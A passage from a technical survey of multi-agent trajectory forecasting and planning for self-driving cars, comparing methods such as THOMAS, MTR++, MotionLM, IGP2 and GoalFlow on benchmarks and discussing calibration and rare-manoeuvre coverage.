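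### Rearranging separate forecasts into scenes

THOMAS keeps the separate forecasts and learns which ones belong together. It assumes that each agent's list already contains a good endpoint, so it only has to match endpoints across the lists.

THOMAS first produces a heatmap for each agent. To do this quickly for many agents, it scores coarse cells 8 m wide over a 192 m square, divides the best 16 into 2 m cells, and divides the best 64 of those into half-metre cells. This takes 1,856 evaluations instead of 147,456. It then chooses K endpoints per agent with HOME's coverage rule.

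The matching step uses a learned vector S for each output scene l and a vector V for each endpoint k of each agent a. The dot product of S and V says how well the endpoint fits the scene, and the agent's position in that scene is a weighted average of its endpoints:

$$p_l^a = \sum_k \frac{\exp(S_l\cdot V_k^a)}{\sum_j \exp(S_l\cdot V_j^a)}\;p_k^a .$$

For the two cars, one scene could put nearly all its weight on A going and B waiting, and another could do the reverse. But if the weights were evenly split, the average would leave a car halfway between going and waiting. Training uses a joint version of the winner-takes-all loss, which corrects only the scene with the lowest average error over all the agents.

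Gilles and colleagues tested this on INTERACTION, with a 3-second horizon and between 1 and 40 agents per scene. The last column gives the share of predicted scenes in which at least two agents collide.

| Method | Marginal miss rate | Joint miss rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer's method, same encoder | 10.5% | 15.7% | 3.4% |
| Heatmap endpoints, not rearranged | 3.8% | 14.8% | 7.2% |
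| Heatmap endpoints, collisions avoided | 3.8% | 14.8% | 2.6% |
| THOMAS | 8.2% | 11.8% | 2.4% |

The third row comes from a simple rule. Once the method has chosen an endpoint for one agent, no other agent in that scene can end in the same place. The rule removed most collisions but left the joint miss rate unchanged. A prediction that both cars wait contains no collision, but it is still wrong if one of them actually goes.

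THOMAS lowered the joint miss rate by 3 percentage points, but its marginal miss rate more than doubled. Gilles and colleagues found that only agents with clearly different options, such as two exits, vary across the rearranged scenes, while most others stay in nearly the same place. This is a sensible use of six scenes, since even three agents with two options each have eight combinations.

On the benchmark's test set, THOMAS had a lower joint miss rate than DenseTNT (17.9% compared with 22.4%), but its predictions contained a collision in 12.8% of scenes. If scenes with collisions also count as misses, THOMAS's rate rises to 25.2%, while DenseTNT's stays at 22.4% because its entry explicitly checks for collisions. It is unclear why THOMAS had so many more collisions here than in the validation results above.

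The computation in THOMAS's matching step seems to grow linearly with the number of agents, not quadratically as *A Hierarchical Hybrid Learning Framework for Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction* (2023) argues. The step needs one score per scene, agent and endpoint, so doubling the agents doubles the scores. Going from 32 to 128 agents raised the whole model's running time from 20 to 31 ms.

THOMAS also has a more basic limit, because it can't add a manoeuvre that is missing from an agent's list. *JAM* (2025) tries to fix this in two stages. The first sorts its queries by type of trajectory, so that the separate forecasts include unlikely types too. The second learns the joint distribution from the scene and these forecasts, guided by a few key waypoints along each one. Unlike an endpoint, the waypoints also show roughly when a car reaches a place.

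### Letting intention queries see each other

*MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connects the agents earlier, while the model is still forming its forecasts. Each agent has 64 intention queries, as in MTR. MTR++ places all the agents' intention points on one map, and each query gathers information from nearby queries, including those of other agents. As in QCNet, positions and directions are relative to the query's own. A query for A crossing the junction can then use information from the queries for B crossing it.

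Shi and colleagues tested these links on Waymo's marginal task, using 20% of the training data. Without links between queries, mAP was 0.348. Linking only queries of the same agent gave 0.351, linking only those of different agents gave 0.354, and using both kinds of link gave 0.375. MTR++ also encodes the map once for all agents, so a forecast for 32 agents takes 118 ms, compared with 193 ms for MTR, and uses a third of the memory.

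On the interactive test set, MTR++ raised mAP from MTR's 0.204 to 0.233 and lowered the miss rate from 44.1% to 41.4%. The links make each agent's forecast better informed, but MTR++ still ranks the 36 pairs by multiplying the two agents' confidences, which treats the agents as independent. Even if the links gave A and B the correct probabilities of going, 0.6 and 0.4, the product for both going would still be 0.24.

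### Predicting whole scenes

Parallel ModeSeq, the faster version of ModeSeq that won Waymo's interactive challenge in 2025, predicts six complete scenes and gives each a single confidence directly, without multiplying confidences. Each scene has one feature vector per agent, and attention passes information between the vectors within a scene. The network then takes the largest value of each feature across the agents and computes the scene's confidence from the result. One scene can therefore represent A going first, with confidence 0.6, and another B going first, with confidence 0.4. Training applies ModeSeq's earliest-match rule to whole scenes.

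The table combines test results from Shi and colleagues with a 2025 leaderboard snapshot from Zhou and colleagues. Waymo changed mAP in 2024, so the old and new values need separate columns.

| Model | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP, old | mAP, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recurrent baseline | 5.03 m | 77.5% | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| M2I | 2.83 m | 55.4% | 0.124 | – |
| Scene Transformer | 2.19 m | 49.4% | 0.119 | – |
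| MTR | 2.06 m | 44.1% | 0.204 | – |
| MTR++ | 1.95 m | 41.4% | 0.233 | – |
| IMPACT | 2.27 m | 43.2% | – | 0.266 |
| TrajFlow | 2.15 m | 41.8% | – | 0.253 |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 1.69 m | 37.8% | – | 0.295 |

The baseline's other scores are identical in both sources, so minFDE and miss rate are comparable across the whole table. On these two scores, MTR++, from 2023, beats every entry in the 2025 snapshot except Parallel ModeSeq. So improving the separate forecasts and multiplying their confidences was still competitive two years later. Parallel ModeSeq's lead is large and holds on every score. The snapshot doesn't mark which entries combine several models, so some of the lead may come from that or from the encoder.

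The winning entry still misses more than a third of cases, with miss rates of 28% for vehicles, 36% for pedestrians and 49% for cyclists. Its most confident forecasts overlap with another road user 19% of the time. The benchmark requires predictions for only two road users at a time, so two forecasts that are consistent with each other can still collide with a third road user.

### Generating motion step by step

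MotionLM, a 2023 model from Waymo, has no goals, anchors or intention points. It treats motion rather as a language model treats text. At each step, the model chooses a token for every agent from a fixed list of small movements, and each choice depends on what all the agents have done so far:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t}\prod_{a} p(y_t^a \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where y with superscript a and subscript t is agent a's token at step t, and y with subscript <t contains all the agents' earlier tokens. With half-second steps, an 8-second forecast takes 16 of them.

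Within a single step, the agents' choices are independent, so A and B may both start to move. At the next step, each car's token depends on the other having started, so one of them can brake. The forecast can therefore include hesitation and yielding without the model labelling one car as the influencer in advance. It also distinguishes a car that goes at once from one that waits, even if both end in the same place, because their tokens differ from the first step onward. The model never has to list combinations of goals, however many agents there are.

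The main drawback is the reliance on sampling. One pass through the 16 steps gives one possible future for the scene, so the model has to generate many and group them into six. The share of samples in each group serves as that group's probability. As with a CVAE, a rare outcome, such as both cars going, may not appear in any sample. Goal-based models score such an outcome directly, although the two-car example shows that a score from multiplied probabilities can be badly wrong.

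MotionLM can generate its samples in parallel, but it has to generate the steps within each sample one after another. Parallel ModeSeq produces its six scenes in a single pass, which takes about 48 ms. MotionLM also trains on recorded tokens but forecasts from tokens it has predicted itself, so an early error in one car's predicted motion can change the rest of the forecast for all the others.

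## What a planner can rely on

A self-driving car's planner receives a few possible futures for each road user, usually with a probability for each, and has to decide what the car does next. One standard method gives every plan a cost in every predicted future and picks the plan with the lowest average cost:

$$C(a) = \sum_k p_k\, c(a, s_k),$$

where a is a plan for the car, s_k is the k-th predicted trajectory, p_k is its probability, and c is the cost of following plan a if that trajectory happens.

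Suppose the car is about to drive straight through a junction, and an oncoming car might turn across its path. The planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision, 5 to slowing down, and 0 to keeping the same speed if the other car doesn't turn. If the turn has probability p, keeping the same speed has an average penalty of 1,000p, so the planner should slow down whenever p is above 0.5%.

| True chance of the turn | Chance in the forecast | What the planner does | Result |
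|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | slows down | correct |
| 3% | 0.3% | keeps its speed | 3% risk of a collision |
| 3% | no such trajectory | keeps its speed | 3% risk of a collision |
| 0.1% | 3% | slows down | needless delay |

The planner makes the same decision here whether the forecast underestimates the probability of a turn or omits the turn entirely, but engineers can compensate only for the underestimate. If they raise the cost of a collision to 10,000, a forecast probability of 0.3% gives an average cost of 30, and the car slows down. The car also brakes needlessly more often, because it now slows for any risk above 0.05%. Raising the collision cost doesn't help with a missing turn, because the planner multiplies that cost by zero.

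The formula also needs correct timing along each path and, with several agents nearby, combinations of futures that could really happen together.

### Readable goals in IGP2

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, a system whose decisions an engineer can trace back to the goals behind them. These goals are places, such as a roundabout exit or the visible end of a road. They have no fixed time, so they are closer to short-range destinations than to positions at the end of a prediction horizon.

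IGP2 assumes that drivers take sensible routes to their goals. For each possible goal of another vehicle, it calculates the reward r̂ of the best drive there from the place where the vehicle first appeared. It then calculates the reward r̄ of a drive that starts with what the vehicle actually did and continues as well as possible. The rewards take account of things like travel time and comfort. The probability of goal G is

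$$p(G \mid \text{track}) \propto p(G)\,\exp\!\big(\beta(\bar r - \hat r)\big),$$

where p(G) is the probability before any observation and β is a constant, which Albrecht and colleagues set to 1. A driver who moves into the exit lane loses nothing if the goal is the exit, but loses time if the goal is straight on. If that loss is 2 and the goals start out equally likely, the exit gets a probability of 0.88.

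The planner then simulates 30 short drives every second. In each one, it samples a goal for every other vehicle according to these probabilities, and one of up to two trajectories to that goal. It tests manoeuvres for its own car in these simulations and chooses the manoeuvre that works best.

This makes the reasons for a decision fairly easy to follow. In one test, a car slows to a stop before a junction. It would have no reason to stop if it were going straight on, so IGP2 infers that the car is waiting to turn across the oncoming traffic, and pulls out while the car waits. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a method for automatically explaining IGP2's decisions.

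Albrecht and colleagues ran the same planner with different predictions in simulation, with 100 variations of each scenario. These are the average driving times:

| Prediction given to the planner | Joining a road | Entering a roundabout | Merging into a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals, with probabilities | 7.2 s | 8.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Only the most likely goal and path | 7.2 s | 8.4 s | 10.4 s |
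| Constant speed along the lane | 9.8 s | 10.5 s | 12.8 s |
| Always wait for priority traffic | 12.9 s | 10.9 s | 16.8 s |

Using only the most likely goal was slightly faster but less safe. In modified versions of the roundabout and merging scenarios, the other car slowed as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated straight on. The planner that considered only the most likely goal collided in 2–3% of these runs, while the planner that considered all the goals had no collisions. The difference is probably only a few collisions, but one would expect this result.

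The full version can still miss unlikely goals because it samples them at random. If a goal has a probability of 3%, there is a 40% chance that all 30 simulated drives will miss it (0.97³⁰ = 0.40). Replanning a second later reduces the chance of missing it both times to 16%. The settings also gave a collision the same reward, −1, as a search that stopped before reaching the goal, so the planner had no added incentive to avoid crashing.

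The tests favoured IGP2 in other ways. The simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, whereas real drivers' behaviour won't fit that list as neatly. A simulated detector also gave each driver's current manoeuvre a probability of 0.9.

### Destinations that the map leaves out

IGP2 can account for an unlikely goal only if it is on the system's list of possible goals, which comes mainly from the road layout. Forecasting models that place their candidates along lanes have the same limitation. They may have no candidate for an illegal U-turn, a van stopping on the verge, or a car turning into an unmapped driveway.

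For pedestrians, the equivalent mistake would be to place candidate goals only on pavements and crossings. TNT's grid and MTR's points from recorded walks avoid this. Both models can represent someone crossing mid-block, but they may give it too low a probability if the training data contains few examples.

The main argument for dropping map constraints is safety. In the HOME paper, Gilles and colleagues argue that accidents happen because of the one case where no prediction covered what the driver did and the error was several metres, and rarely because a forecast is half a metre off. A heatmap over the whole scene can at least give every place some probability.

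Most drivers follow lanes, and a model that uses this fact forecasts their paths better. GoalNet's much smaller sideways errors support this, and GOHOME lost almost no accuracy when it drew its heatmap only along lanes.

Both arguments can be right, since rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. A sensible compromise is to put most candidates on lanes and keep a few for everything else. GoalNet does this with an extra trajectory that follows no lane. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, this trajectory gets a probability of 2% when a car stays on its lane path and 27% when a car swings out to pass a vehicle ahead.

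GoalNet's extra trajectory has limits. It mostly continues the vehicle's current motion, so it helps once a driver has begun to leave the lane, but not much before. Also, in the training labels, a vehicle counts as following a path if it stays within 5 m of it. A car that parks 3 m to the side of the centreline therefore counts as lane-following, and the model has to learn to predict the parking with its lane-based trajectories.

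### A turn lost in pruning

A model that has a candidate for a dangerous manoeuvre may still discard it when reducing its candidates to six. For example, the oncoming car has a 97% chance of going straight on, but its speed is uncertain, so after 3 seconds it is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 30 m down its lane. It has a 3% chance of turning across the self-driving car's path and ending 12 m ahead and 10 m to the side.

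Six predictions spaced 4 m apart cover the whole stretch of lane, with an average error of 1 m. If one of the six goes to the turn, the other five have to be 4.8 m apart. Their average error is then 1.2 m, and a sixth of the endpoints on the lane are more than 2 m from any of them. The expected scores are:

| Predictions kept | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six along the lane | 1.27 m | 3.0% |
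| Five along the lane and one turning | 1.16 m | 16.2% |

Dropping the turn makes minFDE 11 cm worse but improves the miss rate by about 13 percentage points. If one in 100 benchmark cases is like this, the overall minFDE gets worse by about 1 mm and the overall miss rate improves by 0.13 percentage points. People reading a leaderboard would either miss this change or take it for progress. But the planner now receives six trajectories that all stay in the oncoming lane, and if the model scales their probabilities to add up to 1, it assigns the turn zero probability. The autonomous car then keeps its speed, although it should slow for any risk above 0.5%.

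The selection rule determines how likely the turn must be for the model to keep it. A rule that covers as much probability as possible would keep the turn only if it were more likely than each stretch of lane, which here means a probability above one in seven, or 14%. A rule that minimises distance would keep it above about 2%. Neither rule accounts for the fact that the turn could cause a crash and a slightly wrong speed probably won't.

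The planner soon receives another forecast, and the turn's probability should rise once the other car starts to slow or steer. But by then there is less time to brake gently. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m during a one-second delay.

If the model keeps its original probabilities, as HOME does, the probabilities of the six selected trajectories add up to only 0.97. The planner can tell from the missing 0.03 that some risk may remain, but not where. It is better to use the full set of candidates for the safety check and the six selected trajectories for everything else. For the safety check, the planner would add up the probabilities of all the goals whose paths cross its lane. It needs the paths as well as the goals because the turning car's goal, its position after 3 seconds, is already on the far side of the lane.

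### Calibration

The cost formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of 3% happen about 3% of the time. To check this, one could collect every case in which the model gave a turn across the road a probability between 2% and 4%, and count how many cars turned. Checking rare events takes a lot of data, because a turn with a true probability of 0.5% should happen only about five times in 1,000 cases.

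The main leaderboards don't measure calibration. Waymo's mAP uses only the order of the confidences. The Brier-minFDE score on Argoverse 2 does use their values, but a model can score better by reporting confidences that don't match the true probabilities.

Suppose a car has three possible futures, far apart, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model predicts all three paths perfectly. With the true probabilities, the expected value of the penalty, (1 − p)², is

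$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.324.$$

If the model instead assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the expected penalty falls to 0.300. The score improves even though the model assigns zero probability to a future that happens one time in ten. The older Argoverse score, which adds −log p, has the same flaw because the official code caps the penalty at −log 0.05, or about 3. In this example, assigning zero probability to the third future lowers the expected penalty under the older score from 0.90 to 0.87.

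Because these scores don't reward calibration, a good leaderboard position is weak evidence that a planner can use a model's probabilities without adjustment. IGP2's probabilities are easy to understand, but they aren't necessarily calibrated either. In its tests, the probability of the true goal rose as the system saw more of each drive, but an overconfident system could show the same pattern. The probabilities also depend on β, which nobody fitted to how often drivers take exits. In the exit-lane example, increasing β from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the exit from 0.88 to 0.98.

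### Forecasting scores and driving

We can test whether better forecasting scores mean better driving by giving one planner forecasts from several models and counting the collisions. IGP2's tests come closest to this. They include a version with all the goals and a version with only the most likely one. Both have the same top forecast, so they would get the same score on any metric based on a single prediction, but only one of them had collisions.

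Training data can cause a similar problem. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly released driving model, most recorded driving is so uneventful that a car's current speed explains most of its future speed. A model that learns to keep its speed therefore fits the recordings well, but brakes too late when the car in front slows down. That finding is about models that drive the car, but a forecaster could similarly learn to predict that cars will keep their current speed and still have a low average error.

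Both examples suggest that scores are least informative about rare events, where planners most need good forecasts. A model that is 5 m more accurate on average is still almost certainly better for driving, but a difference of 5 cm may not matter.

### New cities and countries

Benchmarks usually test a model on the same kinds of roads it trained on, while a company that expands its service needs forecasts on new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GoalNet on Uber's own data, more than 100 hours of driving in two American cities. They trained each model only on the first city and then tested it on both. The second city had more unusual road layouts. The table shows the average error over 6 seconds for each model's most likely trajectory:

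| Model | City used in training | New city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalNet | 2.59 m | 2.62 m | 1.2% |
| MTP, three directly regressed trajectories | 2.66 m | 2.89 m | 8.7% |
| MultiPath, 64 template trajectories | 2.86 m | 3.30 m | 15.4% |

GoalNet predicts motion relative to the local lanes, so an unfamiliar bend looks much like a straight road. The other two models have to learn how trajectories bend, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some methods memorise particular road layouts. This is good evidence for map-based candidates in a new city, as long as the city has a detailed map. The test scores only the most likely trajectory, so it doesn't show whether GoalNet still covers rare manoeuvres there.

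*Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* tests a bigger change, from real American roads to simulated German ones. The source data is Waymo's, with about 487,000 training scenarios. The target data comes from CarMaker, a driving simulator, with about 134,000 training scenarios that contain only vehicles. The study trained MTR in several ways and tested every version on both datasets:

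| Training | Miss rate, US data | Miss rate, German simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US data only | 17.2% | 31.5% |
| German simulation only | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Both together | 16.5% | 39.2% |
| US data, then all parts tuned on the simulation | 39.7% | 7.8% |
| US data, then only the encoder tuned | 39.1% | 16.7% |

Without any tuning, the US model misses nearly a third of the endpoints on the simulated roads. Tuning cuts the miss rate to 7.8%, but the tuned model does much worse on the US data than the original. In one US scene, it misses a U-turn that the original model predicted. A company using this approach would need a separate version for each region and would have to make sure each car runs the right one. Tuning only the encoder, which has 8% of the parameters, gives about two thirds of the improvement and takes less training time.

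The study's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that one model for several settings doesn't currently seem realistic. Simulated drivers behave more regularly than real ones, so the tuned model may have learned patterns specific to the simulator rather than anything about driving in Germany. The model trained only on simulated data also did worse on that data than the US model, which had not been trained on it. This suggests a problem with the training set-up, which processed one example at a time to save memory.

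### Choosing the car's own path

Many recent planners choose the car's own path in a similar way, by scoring a set of candidates and picking one. This is easier in some respects than predicting another driver's path. The planner is given the car's route, so it doesn't have to guess which way the car will turn. It also needs only one good candidate, so it can discard an unlikely option without harm if another safe plan remains. If an unlikely option for another driver is discarded, the planner can miss a collision.

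The aim is different too, since a plan has to be safe and make progress, not match what a human driver did.

NAVSIM is a common benchmark for planners. It simulates 4 seconds of driving, during which the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Its main score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress.

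GoalFlow, the flow-matching planner by Xing and colleagues, combines two ratings of each typical endpoint into one score:

$$w_1 \log \delta_{\text{dis}} + w_2 \log \delta_{\text{dac}},$$

where δ_dis estimates how close the endpoint is to where the human driver went, δ_dac estimates whether all four corners of the car would be on the drivable area there, and the weights w balance the two. Because of the logarithm, a candidate with a drivable-area score near zero gets a very low total, however close it is to the human's choice. The final path comes from 128 or 256 trajectories to the best goal. Xing and colleagues added these steps one at a time:

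| Version | Drivable-area score | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| + goal close to the human's endpoint | 96.4 | 88.5 |
| + drivable-area check on the goal | 97.5 | 89.4 |
| + selection among trajectories | 98.3 | 90.3 |

Adding the goal gives GoalFlow its largest gain, but the version without a goal averages all its trajectories, so some of the gain may come from no longer averaging different manoeuvres. GoalFlow also uses a large image network. With the smaller network that many competitors use, and without the final selection step, it scores 85.7, compared with 84.0 for the older planner TransFuser.

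When Xing and colleagues gave GoalFlow the human driver's true endpoint, its score rose only to 92.1. The improvement came mainly from fewer collisions and close calls, perhaps because the true endpoint reveals what the other traffic did. If the human stopped after 10 m, for example, something was probably in the way.

### Adding candidates and ranking them by risk

A planner can still fail if none of its candidate trajectories fits the scene. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) adds candidates to existing planners without retraining them. Its main test uses LAD-Drive, which starts with 20 typical trajectories and estimates a probability for each of six actions, such as turning left or changing lane. The method adds 30 trajectories, divided among the actions according to these probabilities, plus up to five of the best trajectories from the previous moment.

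After the planner has scored this larger set once, the method keeps

$$K = K_{\min} + h\,(K_{\max} - K_{\min})$$

candidates, rounded to a whole number. Here h is the entropy of the scores, scaled so that 0 means one candidate is the clear favourite and 1 means they are all equal. With limits of 4 and 12, a value of 0.5 keeps eight.

On LangAuto, a set of simulated routes, adding action-based candidates raised LAD-Drive's driving score from 68.2 to 72.1. Adding previous trajectories then raised it to 73.4, and adaptive pruning raised it to 75.9. The complete method adds only 2.2 ms to the planner's 45 ms. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the original 20 candidates with 30 action-based ones, the score fell to 62.8, so the broad original set still matters.

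The added candidates supplied 72.5% of the trajectories the planner chose. This figure overstates their value, because the best trajectory from a moment ago will often be nearly the same as the best one now. Some of the gain in driving score may also be noise. Adding 10, 20, 30 and 40 action-based candidates gave scores of 71.1, 69.6, 72.1 and 71.3, and Schmidt and colleagues chose their settings on the same benchmark. A test with a different planner on unfamiliar scenarios is more convincing. In that test, adding previous trajectories and adaptive pruning raised the share of routes completed perfectly from 73% to 78%.

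*RiSE-Drive*, from November 2026, keeps the candidates of an existing planner, DrivoR, and changes how it ranks them. For each of 64 trajectories, it predicts the outcome under four possible developments of the scene and estimates ten quantiles, which describe the range of outcomes from worst to best. The ranking score is

$$J = \mu - 0.5\,(\mu - \text{CVaR}) - 0.1\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the mean of the quantiles, CVaR is the mean of the worst fifth of them, and σ is the spread of outcomes across the four developments.

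Suppose one plan has nine quantiles of 0.9 and one of 0.1, while another has ten of 0.8. The first has the higher mean, 0.82 against 0.80. But its two worst quantiles average only 0.5, so its score is 0.66 before subtracting the spread. The second plan scores higher, at 0.80, because its quantiles are all equal.

RiSE-Drive raised DrivoR's PDMS from 93.1 to 94.2, and its score on a harder version of NAVSIM from 48.3 to 51.3. The no-collision score rose from 98.9 to 99.5, while progress fell slightly, as expected from a more cautious planner. Ranking by risk, which was added last, contributed only 0.3 of the PDMS gain and 0.7 of the gain on the harder version. Most of the rest came from predicting the consequences of each plan in more detail. With only four developments and ten quantiles, the method could miss a danger with a 3% chance of occurring.

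Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026), from September, had already done better, with a PDMS of 95.3 and 57.1 on the harder version. It also scores 64 proposals, but learns them from a planner trained by trial and error in simulation instead of from human driving. The human drivers' own paths match the recordings exactly but have a lower PDMS, 94.8, so a forecast with no error doesn't necessarily get the best driving score. However, DriveZero's advantage is in progress (92.5 against 87.5). The human drivers had a perfect no-collision score, and DriveZero had 99.2.

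### Steering too literally towards a target point

Many planners also receive target points, which are positions on the route ahead that show the car where to go. The network may learn to steer straight at them instead of following the route. If the car is 10 m before a right turn and the target point is 40 m ahead along the route, the point is 30 m down the side road. The straight line to it points 72° to the right and cuts across the corner.

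*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) shows that this habit can help or harm. When the researchers forced a car onto the pavement, two models with target points, TransFuser and TCP, drove back to the centre of the lane. A version of TransFuser that received only a general command got stuck. But in a right turn where the target point was far beyond the bend, both models with target points planned a path off the road. Using attention in TransFuser, instead of averaging the scene into a single vector, reduced the problem.

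The habit persists because following the points is easier than interpreting the camera images. KE:SAI therefore trains its model in stages. The model first learns to perceive the scene, then to drive without target points, and finally to use them. Even in the last stage, training removes each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples have none (0.91³ = 0.75). With the same amount of computing, this approach worked better than giving the planner the points from the start.

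GoalFlow has a related weakness, because its path network trains on the human driver's true endpoint and so learns to rely on the goal it is given. As a check, GoalFlow also generates a trajectory with the goal hidden. If the two differ a lot, it uses the one generated without the goal. This protects against a bad goal, but it could also reject a good one if, for instance, the trajectory without a goal takes the wrong branch at a fork.
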